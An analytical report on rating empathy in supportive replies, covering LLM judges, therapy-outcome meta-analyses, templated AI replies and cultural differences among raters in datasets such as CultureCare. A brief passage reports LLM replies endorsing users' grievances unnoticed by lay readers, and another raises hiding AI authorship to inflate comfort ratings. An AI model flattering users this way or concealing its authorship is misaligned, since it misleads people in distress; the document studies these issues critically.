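Averaging also helps to explain why the LLM judges appear to beat the experts on Endorse, and the researchers warn against concluding that they do. If a third expert had a kappa of 0.40 with each of the first two, that expert's kappa with their average would be about 0.47. The LLM judges did better than this, but with only 60 replies the difference could be chance.

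Lay readers found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, replies without a role averaged 2.73, those in the role of a friend 2.87 and those in the role of a therapist 2.78. The readers could partly tell the roles apart, guessing the right one 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers conclude that good ratings from users shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model avoids endorsing things it shouldn't.

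That is a fair conclusion, but the similar helpfulness scores are weaker evidence for it than the 12 missed endorsements. The friend and therapist replies differed in Endorse by only about 0.3 standard deviations on average, so readers who disliked endorsement would have had little reason to rate one role much lower than the other. Comparing the most and least endorsing replies, regardless of role, would be a better test.

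The study also doesn't show that the endorsements were harmful. The researchers didn't follow anyone up, and they point out that agreement can be right when someone has been treated unfairly. If the sister had said, "I didn't invite you because I enjoy watching you cry", a reply that suggested other explanations would be obtuse. To decide whether an endorsement is a fault, an expert needs to judge both whether the reply contains one and how well the person's message supports it.

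The lay readers were judging replies to other people's posts. The person who wrote a post might notice endorsement even less, because a reply that repeats what she already believes may not seem to her to take a position.

### Whose ratings predict recovery?

Psychotherapy researchers can compare empathy ratings with whether the person got better, which studies of single replies usually can't do. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Empathy correlated with outcome at 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in how well clients did. The results varied a good deal between studies.

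Mad in America, a website that covers psychiatric research, reports that clients' ratings of empathy predicted the outcome of therapy better than therapists' or observers' ratings did. It says the researchers advise therapists to ask regularly how empathic clients find them and to give those views priority.

The previous edition of the meta-analysis, by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, gives a figure for each kind of rating:

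| Who or what measured empathy | Correlation with outcome | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist | 0.20 | 11 |
| Empathic accuracy | 0.08 | 5 |

Tests of empathic accuracy usually measure how well therapists predict clients' answers to questions about themselves, such as a list of symptoms. Accuracy has little relation to outcome in these data, though there are only five results. Whether people feel that you understand their problem may matter more than whether you know what it is.

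In the table, clients' ratings predict outcome better than observers' ratings, but the difference isn't statistically significant. It may also be partly artificial, because clients often supply both the empathy rating and the outcome measure, and someone pleased with their therapy may score everything highly. In the 2011 data, empathy was slightly more predictive when the outcome was a broad measure such as satisfaction, which the researchers say begins to overlap with empathy itself.

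Observers don't have this problem, since they don't report whether the therapy worked. On the older scales they typically heard only two to five minutes of a session, which makes a correlation of 0.25 fairly impressive. But most of these observers were trained raters, so the figure supports using experts and is weak evidence about lay readers.

Observers' ratings correlated only moderately with clients' ratings, although both predicted outcome. Each group may notice something that the other doesn't. This fits Barrett-Lennard's cycle, in which a client rates the empathy received and an observer rates the empathy expressed. The difference is a good reason to collect both ratings, as long as researchers report them separately instead of averaging them.

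The therapist's own rating is a poorer guide than the patient's. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* compared patients' ratings of the clinician's empathy with the clinicians' ratings of themselves. Patients' ratings averaged 85 and clinicians' averaged 62, and the two correlated at only 0.12. Patients who perceived more empathy had better emotional well-being, were more satisfied and were less anxious after the consultation. The clinicians' ratings were unrelated to any of these outcomes. As in psychotherapy, patients' ratings may have matched the outcomes better partly because the same people rated the clinician and reported how they felt.

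None of these correlations proves that empathy causes recovery. Clients who improve early may see their therapist as more understanding, and some clients are easier to understand. Consistent with this, *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, which used software to score therapists' speech, found that the same therapist tended to get lower empathy scores with clients who had more severe symptoms at the start. The empathy scores were unrelated to how much clients improved, although exploring clients' experiences and expressing understanding were associated with better outcomes.

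More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Psychotherapy Relationships* (2025), a chapter in a textbook on science-based therapy, still relies on the 82-study analysis for empathy. For the therapeutic alliance (the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks), it reports that the client's rating predicts outcome best in most studies.

### Are AI replies more empathic than human ones?

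Lay readers have supplied much of the evidence that AI is more empathic than people. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, three LLMs and a group of freelancers with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts. In blind ratings, the human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, compared with 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo, 4.14 for Llama 3.1 and 4.20 for Qwen2.5.

The difference is moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen LLM reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about six times in ten. The result is typical of the field. The researchers cite one review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did.

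They then looked at how the replies were built. Raters marked every place where a reply used one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validation, advice or self-disclosure, which turned each reply into a sequence of tactics. The researchers searched for patterns in these sequences and found that most LLM replies began in much the same way:

1. An expression of the writer's own feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" (optional).
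2. Paraphrasing and validation, in any order and as often as needed.
3. Another expression of feeling or some encouragement (optional).
4. Advice, information and more paraphrasing, again in any order.

A reply to the woman that follows this pattern might be, "It sounds like being left out of the dinner really hurt. Anyone would feel that way. You could tell your sister how it felt when you're both calm." The pattern matched 88 to 92% of each model's replies and 61% of the human ones. Longer versions of the pattern matched 83 to 90% of LLM replies and covered 81 to 92% of the text in the replies they matched.

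Human replies were more varied. The freelancers mentioned a similar experience of their own in about 17% of their replies, while the LLMs never did. Of the popular Reddit comments on a larger set of posts, 68% mentioned such an experience. GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in only 6% of its replies and never offered further help. Newer versions of the models also used the template in the larger set, though less consistently (60 to 83% of replies).

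A template isn't necessarily bad, and people often use one to say the right thing at a funeral. But raters in this study read only a handful of replies to different strangers, so they wouldn't get tired of a pattern that someone who talked to the same chatbot every night might soon recognise.

Paraphrasing also does not always deserve credit. The LLMs paraphrased in 97 to 100% of their replies. Elliott et al. (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, reviewed research on therapists who reflect back what clients have said, and concluded that success depends on timing, delivery and adjustment to the client. A reader who sees a single exchange can recognise a paraphrase but can hardly judge whether it was well timed.

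In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (*Perspectives on Psychological Science*, 2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton criticises the wider claim. He points out that the evidence comes from third-party raters who judged replies to short emotional passages. He also offers a less flattering explanation for the LLMs' good results, which he compares to the wisdom of the crowd. When many people guess an animal's weight, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average is better than most individual guesses. An LLM trained on many people's writing can similarly produce a kind of average of human support, without the clumsy parts.

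Thornton's account fits the template well, and it suggests a problem with comparing average scores. Suppose ten readers rate two replies to the woman, and all ten give the templated reply a 4. The other reply, from someone who describes falling out with her own sister, gets a 5 from five readers and a 2 from the other five. The templated reply averages 4.0 and the other 3.5, although half of the readers preferred the other one. The averages show that the template is the safer choice for a reader you know nothing about, but a friend of the woman's might know which reply she would prefer.

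The human writers in these comparisons are usually strangers or professionals who have seen only one message from the person in distress, so they lack most of what a friend could draw on. The finding that LLMs write better-liked replies than strangers do is well supported, but it doesn't extend to the people someone in distress would normally turn to.

### From readers to recipients

Some experiments have no real recipient. In the relationship-advice study by Festor and colleagues, people and GPT-4 wrote advice to an imaginary friend whose relationship might be ending. Readers could say how empathic the advice sounded, but no rating could come from someone who had needed it.

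Thornton's objection doesn't apply to all of the evidence, because some researchers have asked the recipients. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2024) in which participants wrote about a difficult situation of their own, received a reply from Bing Chat or a person, and rated it. When participants believed a human had written the reply, Bing Chat's replies made them feel more heard than the human ones did. Recipients and outside readers therefore seem to agree that AI does well when it writes a single reply and its authorship is hidden.

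The person in distress and outside readers may differ more in their ratings when they think they know who wrote a reply. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment by Rubin and colleagues (2025) in which participants shared an emotional experience in a chat window and waited for an answer. Participants found replies less empathic when they believed an AI had written them, whether or not one had. In Festor and colleagues' own study, where readers judged advice to somebody else, the label had little effect. Readers gave GPT-4's advice an average of 4.13 for quality when they thought a person had written it and 3.91 when they thought an AI had, and the label's overall effect didn't meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

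It makes sense that the author's identity would matter more to a recipient than to an outside reader. If a friend stays up to answer the woman's message, she learns that somebody cares enough to do that for her, which is no benefit to an outside reader. But the studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, and Ruben and colleagues found a clear penalty for the AI label even among people who only imagined being the patient.

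In *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review both effects and add what they call a paradox. People still prefer empathy from a human, even in some cases where they rate the AI's words more highly. Rubin and colleagues' participants, for example, would wait significantly longer for a person's reply when they could have had an AI's immediately. A rating of the text can't capture this preference because it concerns who wrote the text.

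Thornton compares empathic AI with placebos and argues that even clear benefits might not justify using it. The experiments with labels lend some support to this comparison. If a reply comforts people most when they are wrong about who wrote it, a company could raise recipients' ratings by hiding the author. Researchers who collect such ratings therefore need to report what recipients believed about who wrote the reply.

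Even recipients' ratings usually come minutes after a single reply, from people who described a difficulty because researchers asked them to. People who seek help in a crisis may react differently, and their feelings that night may not predict how they are doing a month later. A clinical trial cited in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* offers more direct evidence of benefit. It suggested that a therapy chatbot built on generative AI can reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. To test whether empathy contributed, researchers would need to ask users to rate the chatbot's empathy during the trial and check whether those who felt better understood later improved more.

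## Why might a rater's culture change the score?

Suppose a woman in Seoul writes, "Since my mother-in-law moved in I've had a lump in my chest and I can't digest anything." Her cousin answers, "Come and stay with us this weekend. I'll make you porridge, and my husband will talk to yours." A rater from Seoul might score the woman's distress as high and the reply as very empathetic, while a rater from Chicago might score the distress as light and the reply as only slightly empathetic.

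There are at least four possible reasons. Two raters may have learned different things about what a lump in the chest means, or have different ideas of what a kind relative does. They may agree about both but use the scale differently. Or the Korean word for "empathetic" on one rater's form may not mean quite the same thing as the English word on the other's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores from CultureCare's in-culture annotators "may reflect cultural bias", which could refer to any of the four.

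| Explanation | Effect on distress scores | Effect on empathy scores | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms for expressing distress | Raters used to restraint, or to a local idiom, see more distress in the same words | Little, unless the reply now seems too slight for the problem | The groups make different predictions about how the writer is coping |
| Norms for good support | Little | The groups prefer different replies | The groups choose differently when they pick the better of two replies |
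| Use of the scale | Scores shift or bunch together for every message | Scores shift or bunch together for every reply | The groups choose the same reply but give it different numbers |
| Language | Depends on the word for "distress" | Depends on the word for "empathy" | A bilingual rater gives different scores in each language |

Most of the evidence comes from psychologists who weren't studying raters, and some of their results fit more than one of these explanations.

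### How people say that they are suffering

A rater who reads "it's been a bit difficult" has to guess how bad things are, and the best guess depends on who uses that phrase where the writer lives. Suppose two towns each have a forum where half the people who post are in serious trouble. In the first town, people complain freely, so perhaps 10% of those in serious trouble would put it so mildly, compared with 40% of everyone else. The chance that a writer who uses the phrase is in serious trouble is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40), or 20%. In the second town, people are more reserved, and the phrase might come from 50% of those in serious trouble and the same 40% of everyone else. The chance there is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40), or 56%. Even a careful rater from the first town would miss a lot of distress in posts from the second.

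There is good evidence that some groups ask for help less openly than others. *Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008) reviews studies in which Asians and Asian Americans sought support less than European Americans did. The main reason was concern about relationships, such as a fear of worrying others or losing face. In one experiment with couples, one partner prepared a stressful speech while the other worked on an easy or a difficult puzzle. Asian Americans asked for more help when their partner had the easy puzzle, while European Americans asked equally often in both cases.

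This suggests that people hold back for the sake of a particular listener. An anonymous post to strangers doesn't burden a partner or embarrass a family, so its writer may have less reason to hold back. A rater who adds a point to every Asian writer's distress score to allow for restraint could easily overcorrect.

Raters may also think less of someone who openly asks for support. Kim and colleagues describe a study in which students watched a video of a young woman after a stressful experience. European Americans viewed her more positively when she explicitly sought support than when she only contacted somebody, while Asian Americans showed the opposite pattern. A rater who finds a message inappropriate might also suspect its writer of exaggerating, though the students in this study were not scoring the woman's distress.

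People can also express suffering in ways that outsiders don't recognise. Choi, Chentsova-Dutton and Parrott (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Somatization in Communicating Distress*, describe two such idioms of distress, which both emphasise the body. *Hwa-byung*, a Korean term that literally means "illness of anger", involves shortness of breath, heat in the face and a lump in the throat or chest. *Shenjing shuairuo*, the Chinese term for neurasthenia or "weakness of nerves", involves fatigue, dizziness and poor memory. Both also include emotional symptoms, but these are less prominent.

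An instrument based mainly on emotions can miss people who talk this way. In a 1993 survey of seven regions of China, only 16 of 19,223 people reported ever having had depression. Choi and colleagues attribute such low rates partly to a mismatch between Western criteria for depression and Chinese ways of communicating distress. CultureCare's distress anchors are also about emotional language, so a rater who followed them closely could score the lump in the chest as light distress.

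Choi and colleagues tested whether bodily complaints work better in Korea. They had 113 Korean students and 119 young Americans write about being treated unfairly, as if they were telling a friend or a therapist. Words for bodily states made up 0.84% of the Koreans' text and 0.42% of the Americans'. Among the Koreans, but not the Americans, people who used more of these words also thought that their account was more effective and would get more empathy.

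However, the Koreans weren't more reserved about their emotions. Negative emotion words made up 3.61% of their text, compared with 2.86% of the Americans'. Separate programs counted the Korean and English words, so small differences don't mean much. But the percentages don't support the idea that Koreans complain about their bodies instead of mentioning their feelings.

In a second study, 84 Koreans and 79 European Americans read two stories, one about a long job search and one about a conflict with a colleague. For some readers the stories ended with the writer feeling sad and depressed, and for others with headaches, dizziness and similar complaints. Readers rated their own sympathy from 1 to 6:

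| | Emotional ending | Bodily ending |
|---|---|---|
| Korean readers | 3.09 | 3.56 |
| American readers | 4.47 | 4.33 |

Bodily complaints increased Koreans' sympathy but not Americans', and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. But sympathy is the reader's own feeling, not a score for distress or empathy. The closest measure to a distress score was a rating of how serious the experience was and how much distress it caused. Ending with bodily complaints raised that rating from 4.42 to 4.65 on average, with no sign that the increase differed between the two countries.

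Korean readers felt more for someone with headaches, but the experiment doesn't show that they saw more distress than Americans did. The symptoms may have been too easy for both groups to understand. Someone who loses weight from stress is clearly struggling in any country, but a sensation of heat in the face might mean much more to a Korean reader than to an American. Psychologists could repeat the experiment with the less familiar symptoms of *hwa-byung* and ask readers how well they expect the writer to cope over the next month.

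### What counts as a kind reply

Brant Burleson and Steven Mortenson made the best-known comparison of comforting messages across cultures, using a scheme that ranks messages by how "person-centred" they are. Messages rank high if they acknowledge someone's feelings, treat them as legitimate and help the person explore them. Messages that criticise the feelings or tell the person how to feel rank low. Expressions of sympathy and attempts at distraction rank in between.

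*The experience and effects of emotional support* (Burleson, 2003) reports that native-born Chinese and American participants rated 27 emotional support messages in their own languages. Both groups preferred the highly person-centred messages. But the Chinese participants rated the least person-centred messages as more sensitive than the Americans did, and the most person-centred ones as somewhat less sensitive. The type of message explained more of the variation in ratings than culture did.

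Burleson suggests that Chinese people can take a friend's concern for granted and therefore rely less on the exact words. But the result might also come from how Chinese and American raters use rating scales. Suppose everybody feels the same about a terrible message and an excellent one. Americans score them 1 and 5, while Chinese raters, who prefer to avoid the ends of the scale, score them 2 and 4. This matches the pattern Burleson and Mortenson found, with Chinese raters scoring the terrible message higher and the excellent one lower than Americans do.

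Avoiding the ends of a scale can shrink the difference between two scores, but it can't reverse their order. A reversal is therefore better evidence that people want different things. When Burleson and Mortenson asked about goals, Americans considered it more important to deal with a distressed person's emotions than with the problem, while the Chinese put the problem first. To someone who puts the problem first, an offer to speak to the husband is a caring reply, even if it doesn't mention feelings.

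Sympathy cards show another reversal, between two Western countries. In *Focusing on the negative*, Koopmann-Holm and Tsai (2014) compared German and American cards. According to the summary in *Cultural Scripts of Traumatic Stress*, the German cards were more likely to acknowledge grief and show images of death, and less likely to show living things. Koopmann-Holm and Tsai also found that European Americans wanted to avoid negative feelings more than Germans did.

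They then looked for a connection between the two findings. Participants imagined that an acquaintance's father had just died and chose a card to send her (Stanford University, 2015). Before choosing, some were in a "push negative away" condition and others in a "pull negative closer" condition. Those in the first condition were less likely to choose cards with negative content, whichever country they came from. This is evidence that wanting to avoid negative feelings affects how people express sympathy, but it doesn't prove that this desire accounts for the whole difference between Germans and Americans.

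Raters judge replies rather than choose them, so the closest evidence comes from a later study. *What constitutes a compassionate response?* (Koopmann-Holm, Bruchmann and colleagues, 2021) asked 152 Americans and 315 Germans how comforting they would find receiving various cards. Americans found negative cards less comforting than Germans did and positive cards more comforting. The desire to avoid negative feelings explained part of the difference. *Compassion in Mexico and the United States* (Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues, 2025) reports that the order of preference also reverses: Americans see the positive cards as more compassionate, while Germans see the negative ones that way. If Americans simply used more of the scale, that could explain the differences in comfort ratings, but not this reversal.

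A German rater may therefore give a low score to a reply that tells a bereaved son to treasure his memories, while an American may give a low score to one that dwells on how terrible the loss is. Both raters want the reply to comfort him, but they differ on what would do so. CultureCare's empathy anchors don't determine which reply should score higher, because either could be read as validating the son's feelings.

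### Support without talking about the problem

The cousin in Seoul offers porridge and company and doesn't ask how the woman feels. Kim and colleagues would call part of this implicit support, the comfort people get from others without discussing the problem. Explicit support involves asking for and receiving advice, practical help or emotional comfort.

*Cultural differences in the impact of social support* compares two kinds of social support in an experiment with students who had to do mental arithmetic and give a speech. Beforehand, some wrote about a group they were close to, some wrote a letter asking people close to them for advice and support, and the rest did a neutral writing task. Asian Americans reported less stress, and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva, after writing about the group than after writing the letter. European Americans showed the opposite pattern.

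The cortisol results are useful because scale use and translation can't affect them. But nobody in the experiment received a reply, so although it shows that having to ask for help can be stressful, it doesn't show that a question such as "How are you feeling about it all?" would be unwelcome.

A diary study suggests that step is less secure. For a week, Korean and European American students recorded the most stressful event of each day, the people they had discussed it with, and the people they had spent time communicating with but hadn't told about it. Koreans were more satisfied with their day when they had more contact of either kind, although discussing the problem was also associated with regret and shame. For European Americans, only discussing it was associated with satisfaction. Discussing the problem seems to have helped the Koreans in this study, but also to have brought them regret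 and shame that it didn't bring the Americans.

In *Cultural Differences in Support Provision*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2015) observed friends during a stressful laboratory task. Friends with better relationships gave more emotion-focused support, but the link was stronger among European Americans than among Asian Americans. This suggests that a rater who takes a lack of emotional language as a lack of care would be wrong more often about Asian American friends.

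Based on these findings, some raters would likely give lower scores to replies that press a person to open up and higher scores to replies that offer company. This difference may not appear if raters follow EPITOME or Lend an Ear closely, since both reward questions that encourage the person to say more.

For advice, the evidence of a cultural difference is weaker than the theory. Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, notes that offering solutions is a normal way to show care in many collectivist cultures, which emphasise group harmony and obligations. Feng therefore expected Chinese people to need less emotional support alongside advice. In the experiment, 572 American and 540 Chinese students imagined failing an exam or being underpaid, and read a friend's advice about it. The advice stayed the same, but the friend offered emotional support before it, after it or not at all.

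Participants rated the advice at 5.74 out of 7 when support came first, 5.49 when it came afterwards and 5.15 when there was none. Americans rated advice with emotional support higher than Chinese participants did (5.81 against 5.41), which Feng counts as partial confirmation of the prediction. But Americans also rated the advice higher overall (5.72 against 5.25), and the benefit of adding support didn't differ significantly between the countries. The data suggest that both groups like some sympathy before a friend tells them what to do. They are weaker evidence about unwanted advice, because the student in each scenario had made clear that they didn't know what to do.

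### What does a 4 mean?

Raters who agree about a reply can still give it different scores, and one reason is response style. Feng notes that Asians tend to use the middle of rating scales and European Americans the ends. The standard reference for this difference is a 1995 paper by Chen, Lee and Stevenson, who compared East Asian and North American students.

A simple model of this habit is:

score = m + s × (opinion − m)

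Here m is the middle of the scale, and s is how much of the scale the rater uses. On a five-step scale, a rater with s = 0.5 gives a 4 when their opinion is 5 and a 2 when it is 1. A preference for the middle lowers the average score for good replies and raises it for bad ones, so a researcher who compared only good replies could easily mistake it for strictness. On a three-step distress scale, this preference produces a lot of 2s.

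Feng's data provide a test of the model. If Chinese students simply used less of the scale, all their average scores should be closer to the midpoint of 4 than the Americans' scores, by about the same proportion. For the quality of the advice, the American average was 1.72 above the midpoint and the Chinese average was 1.25 above it, or about 27% closer. But when the students rated how likely they were to follow the advice, both averages were about 5.1. A general preference for the middle would have affected both questions, so it can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps Americans praise a friend's advice more generously but are no more likely to follow it.

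The same check helps with the Korean experiment, in which Americans reported far more sympathy than Koreans did. Koreans' sympathy scores were close to 3.5, the middle of the scale, as response style would predict. But their ratings of how badly the events had affected the writers of the stories averaged 4.43, not much below the Americans' 4.66. Choi and colleagues suggest that Koreans may feel less sympathy for people outside their own group, and the writers were strangers. The procedure also differed between the countries. The Koreans filled in paper forms in a classroom with 10 to 30 other people, and the Americans answered online.

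Scores can also differ because words such as "very" and "slightly" require a comparison. Someone asked whether they are tall will usually think of the people around them. In 2002, the psychologist Steven Heine and his colleagues argued that this distorts the results of cross-cultural questionnaires, a problem known as the reference-group effect. People from two cultures that differ greatly in a trait can give themselves the same score for it because they compare themselves with others in their own culture.

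Feng's participants may show this effect. They rated their agreement with statements such as "My relationships with my friends and family are more important than my personal accomplishments". Researchers usually describe China as much more collectivist than the United States, but the Chinese students averaged 5.25 and the Americans 5.15. We can't tell from the averages whether the students really were that similar or the two groups judged themselves by different standards.

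Raters may judge empathy against what they are used to. An online message that says "thinking of you" may seem slightly empathetic if your relatives bring food whenever you are ill, but very empathetic if you are used to forums where people tell each other to grow up. When raters score only replies from their own culture, this can hide a real difference between cultures, because each group's typical reply will get a middling score.

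In distress scores, the reference-group effect can look much like a difference in norms of expression. A rater from a town where people complain loudly might give a quiet post a 1 because the writer sounds calmer than the rater's neighbours, though the rater may still realise that the writer is struggling. Researchers could check this by asking raters a concrete question, such as whether the writer probably slept last night. If both groups give the same answer but different distress scores, they agree about how the writer is doing but use the scale differently.

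### What does "empathy" mean in another language?

English speakers use "empathy" to mean several things, and translation adds to the ambiguity. A German questionnaire might use *Mitgefühl*, which is close to "compassion", or *Einfühlungsvermögen*, the ability to feel one's way into another person's situation. A cold but accurate reply could score well on *Einfühlungsvermögen* and badly on *Mitgefühl*.

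There is some evidence that people from different cultures divide up the concept of empathy differently. *The cultural shaping of compassion* (Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, 2017) discusses the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire about trait empathy. English speakers' answers formed four groups: imagining the feelings of fictional characters, taking another person's point of view, feeling concern for others, and becoming distressed when others suffer. Among Chinese speakers, taking another's point of view and feeling concern formed a single group.

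If Chinese raters also combine understanding and concern when they score a reply, they might give the cold but accurate one a lower score for understanding because it shows little concern. But the questionnaire asks people about themselves, so this is only a guess about how they would rate others. The result might also reflect the wording of the Chinese items more than the way Chinese speakers think.

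Hernandez and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to separate language from norms. People in Mexico and the United States repeatedly picked the image that looked most like a compassionate face, and the researchers combined each group's choices into a composite face. The Mexican composite looked sadder and less happy than the American one. Mexicans were also more likely to say that a compassionate response involves sharing the other person's emotion.

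Because participants chose pictures instead of giving scores, their response style can't explain the result. But they still had to interpret the word "compassionate" or its translation. Mexicans may want a sadder face from someone who comforts them, or the word they read may suggest sadness more strongly than the English one. The sympathy card task is better in this respect, since participants can pick a card to send without deciding what "compassionate" means.

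Researchers usually check translations by having a second person translate the text back into the original language, as Choi and colleagues did for their Korean materials. They also left words such as "angry" and "upset" out of the writing instructions, in case these suggested different things in the two languages. Back-translation catches mistakes but can miss differences in tone. For example, one of their sympathy items asked about pity, which can sound condescending in English, but a correct Korean translation might not sound that way.

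Some words have no close equivalent in other languages. In *Multilingual, Not Multicultural*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2025) made a Korean dataset by rewriting English conversations about emotional situations instead of just translating them, partly to include *jeong* (roughly, an affectionate bond that grows over time) and *han* (a lasting sorrow mixed with resentment). A rater who read either word in translation would understand it less fully than one who grew up with it.

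Asking bilingual people to rate the same replies with the form in each language would help test whether the word for "empathy" affects scores, because the rater and the reply stay the same. But reading Korean may also bring Korean norms to mind, so a change in the scores would show that the language of the form matters without proving that the word was responsible.

### Differences between people from the same culture

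Feng's data show that people from the same country differ widely in their ratings, but not that nationality is unimportant. Culture explained about 5% of the variation in ratings of the advice. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about 63% of the time.

Nationality can be a poor guide to any one rater's scores and still affect which of two chatbots gets the higher average, because researchers usually average the scores of many raters. Individual differences mostly cancel out in an average, but a difference between national groups doesn't. With 100 raters from each country, chance would typically move the difference between the two countries' averages by about 0.14 points, far less than the 0.47 points that Feng found.

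Feng recommends measuring people's values directly instead of assuming them from nationality. Participants rated how independent they felt from others, and Feng split them into high and low groups regardless of country. The high group rated advice with emotional support 5.83, and the low group rated it 5.42. Americans and Chinese differed by almost the same amount, which suggests that independence might explain the national difference.

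But response style could also produce this result. People who tend to agree with statements will say both that they are independent and that the advice is good. They should also agree that their relationships matter more than their accomplishments, which is a sign of interdependence. Ratings of the advice did correlate with interdependence (0.14) as well as with independence (0.21). The correlation with interdependence is odd if people liked the advice because they were independent.

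National averages also hide differences between groups within a country. Burleson describes a study of comforting messages in which person-centredness explained 74% of the variation in European Americans' ratings, 45% in Asian Americans' and 32% in African Americans'. In *Do We Need to Put God into Emotional Support?*, Samter, Morse and Whaley asked 197 African-American and white students to rate messages with and without references to God, prayer and faith, and found several differences between the two groups. If researchers report only that their raters were American, another team could recruit a different mix of Americans and get different scores.

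Broad labels such as "collectivist" are even less reliable. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an earlier study of 598 people, in which participants from Mexico and Chile expressed emotions more strongly than European Americans did. Because Latin American cultures are often described as collectivist, a rater who had read only about East Asia might expect Mexicans to hide their feelings and correct scores for a restraint that these data don't show.

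The studies cover a narrow range of people. Most of the participants were young, many were students, and the Chinese participants in Burleson and Mortenson's study were attending an American university. Burleson notes that they may have been more individualistic than people who had stayed in China. The real differences could therefore be larger than these studies suggest, and they could be different for older people or people who never went to university.

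Turning these averages into instructions for raters would be a mistake. A conscientious rater who is told that Koreans express distress through their bodies may infer despair from a Korean student's headache after a night out. It is safer to tell raters that a physical complaint can be a sign of distress and have them look for other evidence in the message. Researchers can also ask each rater what they would want to hear in the writer's place, since the answer is a better guide to that rater's standards than their nationality.

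## What do scores show when raters judge only their own culture?

In CultureCare, replies to Arabic posters averaged 3.27 out of 5 for empathy, and replies to Chinese posters averaged 2.15. Raters scored only replies to posters from their own culture, so the gap could come from the replies, the raters, or both.

People wrote all of these replies. Liu and colleagues took the top-voted comment under each Reddit post, treating upvotes as a sign of good support. One in-culture rater labelled each post and its reply, and a second person from the same culture checked the labels. The counts per post and per reply below come from dividing the published totals.

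| | Arabic | Jewish | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 110 | 92 | 119 | 141 |
| Replies | 104 | 88 | 100 | 126 |
| Average empathy of replies (1–5) | 3.27 | 3.18 | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| Average distress intensity (1–3) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| Distress passages marked per post | 3.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Support messages marked per reply | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Posts entirely in English | 74% | 97% | 16% | 93% |

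The paper gives two figures for distress in the Jewish posts: 1.89 in the main text and 2.07 in the appendix. The appendix figure is probably right. When the four groups are weighted by their number of posts, it gives the published overall average of 1.89, while the main-text figure gives only 1.86. The 1.89 in the main text is probably the overall average, copied there by mistake.

Liu and colleagues suggest that these averages may arise because Jewish and German posters express distress more vividly, and because people replying to Arabic and Jewish posters offer more explicit support. But they also warn that the scores "may reflect culturally internalized norms", meaning standards that the raters absorbed growing up and apply without noticing. They plan to have people from outside each culture score the same content.

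### Two explanations that fit equally well

For each group, the average score has four parts:

average = baseline + text effect + rater effect + interaction

- The text effect is how much better or worse the group's replies are, whoever rates them.
- The rater effect is how generous the group's raters are, whatever they rate.
- The interaction is anything that depends on the combination, such as raters understanding replies from their own culture better than other people's.

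Measuring the text effect would require the same raters to score both groups' replies. Measuring the rater effect would require both groups of raters to score the same replies. CultureCare has neither, so half the cells in a table of Arabic and Chinese scores are empty. Here is one way to fill them in, if only the replies differ:

| | Arabic raters | Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to Arabic posters | 3.27 | 3.27 (invented) |
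| Replies to Chinese posters | 2.15 (invented) | 2.15 |

And here is another, if only the raters differ:

| | Arabic raters | Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to Arabic posters | 3.27 | 2.15 (invented) |
| Replies to Chinese posters | 3.27 (invented) | 2.15 |

Both tables fit the real averages exactly. If only the replies differ, Chinese posters are getting worse support, which probably needs fixing. But if only the raters differ, both groups are getting equally good support and the Chinese raters score more strictly.

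The replies to Chinese posters could even be better than the replies to Arabic posters. Suppose every rater would score them half a point higher, but Arabic raters score everything 1.62 points higher than Chinese raters do. Arabic raters would then give 3.27 to the replies to Arabic posters and 3.77 to the replies to Chinese posters, while Chinese raters would give 1.65 and 2.15. Since each group rated only the replies to its own posters, Liu and colleagues would still have observed averages of 3.27 and 2.15.

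The gap of 1.12 is the text difference plus the rater difference, but the gap alone doesn't determine either one, because any two numbers that add up to 1.12 would fit. An interaction between text and rater adds a third unknown. For example, if Arabic raters favour replies from their own culture and Chinese raters don't, part of the gap comes from that preference.

Using a hundred Chinese raters instead of a few would make the 2.15 a more precise estimate of what Chinese raters think of these replies, but we still wouldn't know what anyone else thinks of them.

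This problem is familiar in exams and sports judging. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) describes what happens when groups of judges and performers never overlap. *Subset connectedness*, in the Winsteps manual for his rating software, gives the example of one panel that rates the boys and another that rates the girls. The software still produces an estimate for every child, but these estimates are just one of infinitely many sets that fit the ratings equally well.

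To get an answer, analysts can assume that the two sets of performers are equally good on average, which attributes the whole gap to the judges, or that the judges are equally lenient, which attributes it all to the performers. Linacre says that either choice is partly arbitrary, even if the organisers assigned performers to judges at random or trained all the judges together. The case for assuming equally good replies is weaker in CultureCare, because nobody can assign Reddit users to cultures at random. Its raters did share written guidelines, which is some reason to assume equal leniency, but the guidelines leave plenty of room for different ideas of what "deep understanding and support" looks like.

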